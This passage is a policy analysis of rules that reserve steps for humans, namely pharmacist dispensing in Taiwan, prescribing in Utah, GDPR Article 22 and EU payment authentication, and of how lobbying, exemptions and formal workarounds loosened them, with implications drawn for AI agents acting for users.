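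Authentication establishes that the customer, rather than a thief, is paying. It was never meant to prevent a bad purchase by the customer's own agent. American law has no general authentication requirement and relies more on liability, capping a credit card holder's losses from unauthorized charges at $50. But if a cardholder gave the agent her card and told it to buy insurance, a bad purchase may well count as authorized, and neither approach then gives her much protection.

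### What held and what gave way

| Rule | Step it reserves | What loosened it | What has held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispensing in Taiwan | A pharmacist hands over the drug | Doctors won the right to employ the pharmacist | Lower prescribing in clinics that didn't hire one |
| Prescribing in Utah | A licensed practitioner authorizes the drug | The state suspended enforcement for named companies | The rule for every other company, and for controlled substances |
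| Article 22 of the GDPR | A person takes decisions with serious effects | Exceptions for contracts and consent; a new law in Britain | Courts' refusal to count symbolic reviews |
| Authenticating payments in the EU | The payer approves each payment | Exemptions for low-risk payments, and mandates | Approval of larger payments to unfamiliar recipients |

Technical progress alone didn't remove any of these frictions. It had the most influence in Utah, where a company could ask the state to suspend its rule because an AI could plausibly handle renewals. But the state did so before anyone had tested the AI on renewals in practice, and hoped the pilot would provide that evidence. A shortage of doctors motivated the state as much as the technology did. In payments, better fraud detection does widen the exemptions, because regulators decided in advance that it should.

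Lobbying mattered more. Taiwan's doctors won the concession that undid much of the reform, Korea's doctors got higher fees, and European companies got more time. In each case the cost fell on a small, organized group, while the many patients and borrowers mostly didn't know what they stood to lose. Some of the objections had merit, though. European standards were late, and a reform that provokes a doctors' strike also harms patients.

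Evasion was most successful where the rule specified only who must perform the step. Taiwanese clinics, for example, met the wording of the rule by hiring a pharmacist. Courts applying Article 22 have done better because they ask whether the person could and did influence the result. This takes longer and costs more, because a judge has to examine each company's practice, while an inspector can quickly see whether a clinic has a pharmacist.

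It also matters whether anyone who can enforce a rule benefits from enforcing it. A European bank that skips authentication generally has to cover fraud losses itself, so it has a reason to authenticate. A rejected borrower or a dismissed driver has a reason to sue. In a Taiwanese clinic, the doctor and the pharmacist both gained from the workaround, the insurer paid, and the patient got her medicine without a second trip. An AI agent's user and supplier are in the same position as the doctor and the pharmacist when the agent's mistakes harm someone else.

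Finally, the exceptions differ in what happens if nobody acts. Utah's agreements last at most twelve months unless the state extends them, and either side can end them at any time. The old rule then applies again, so if the pilots go badly, the state can simply let the agreements expire. Taiwan's concession had no end date, and clinics built their businesses around it. Tightening it now would take income away from most of the country's primary care doctors.
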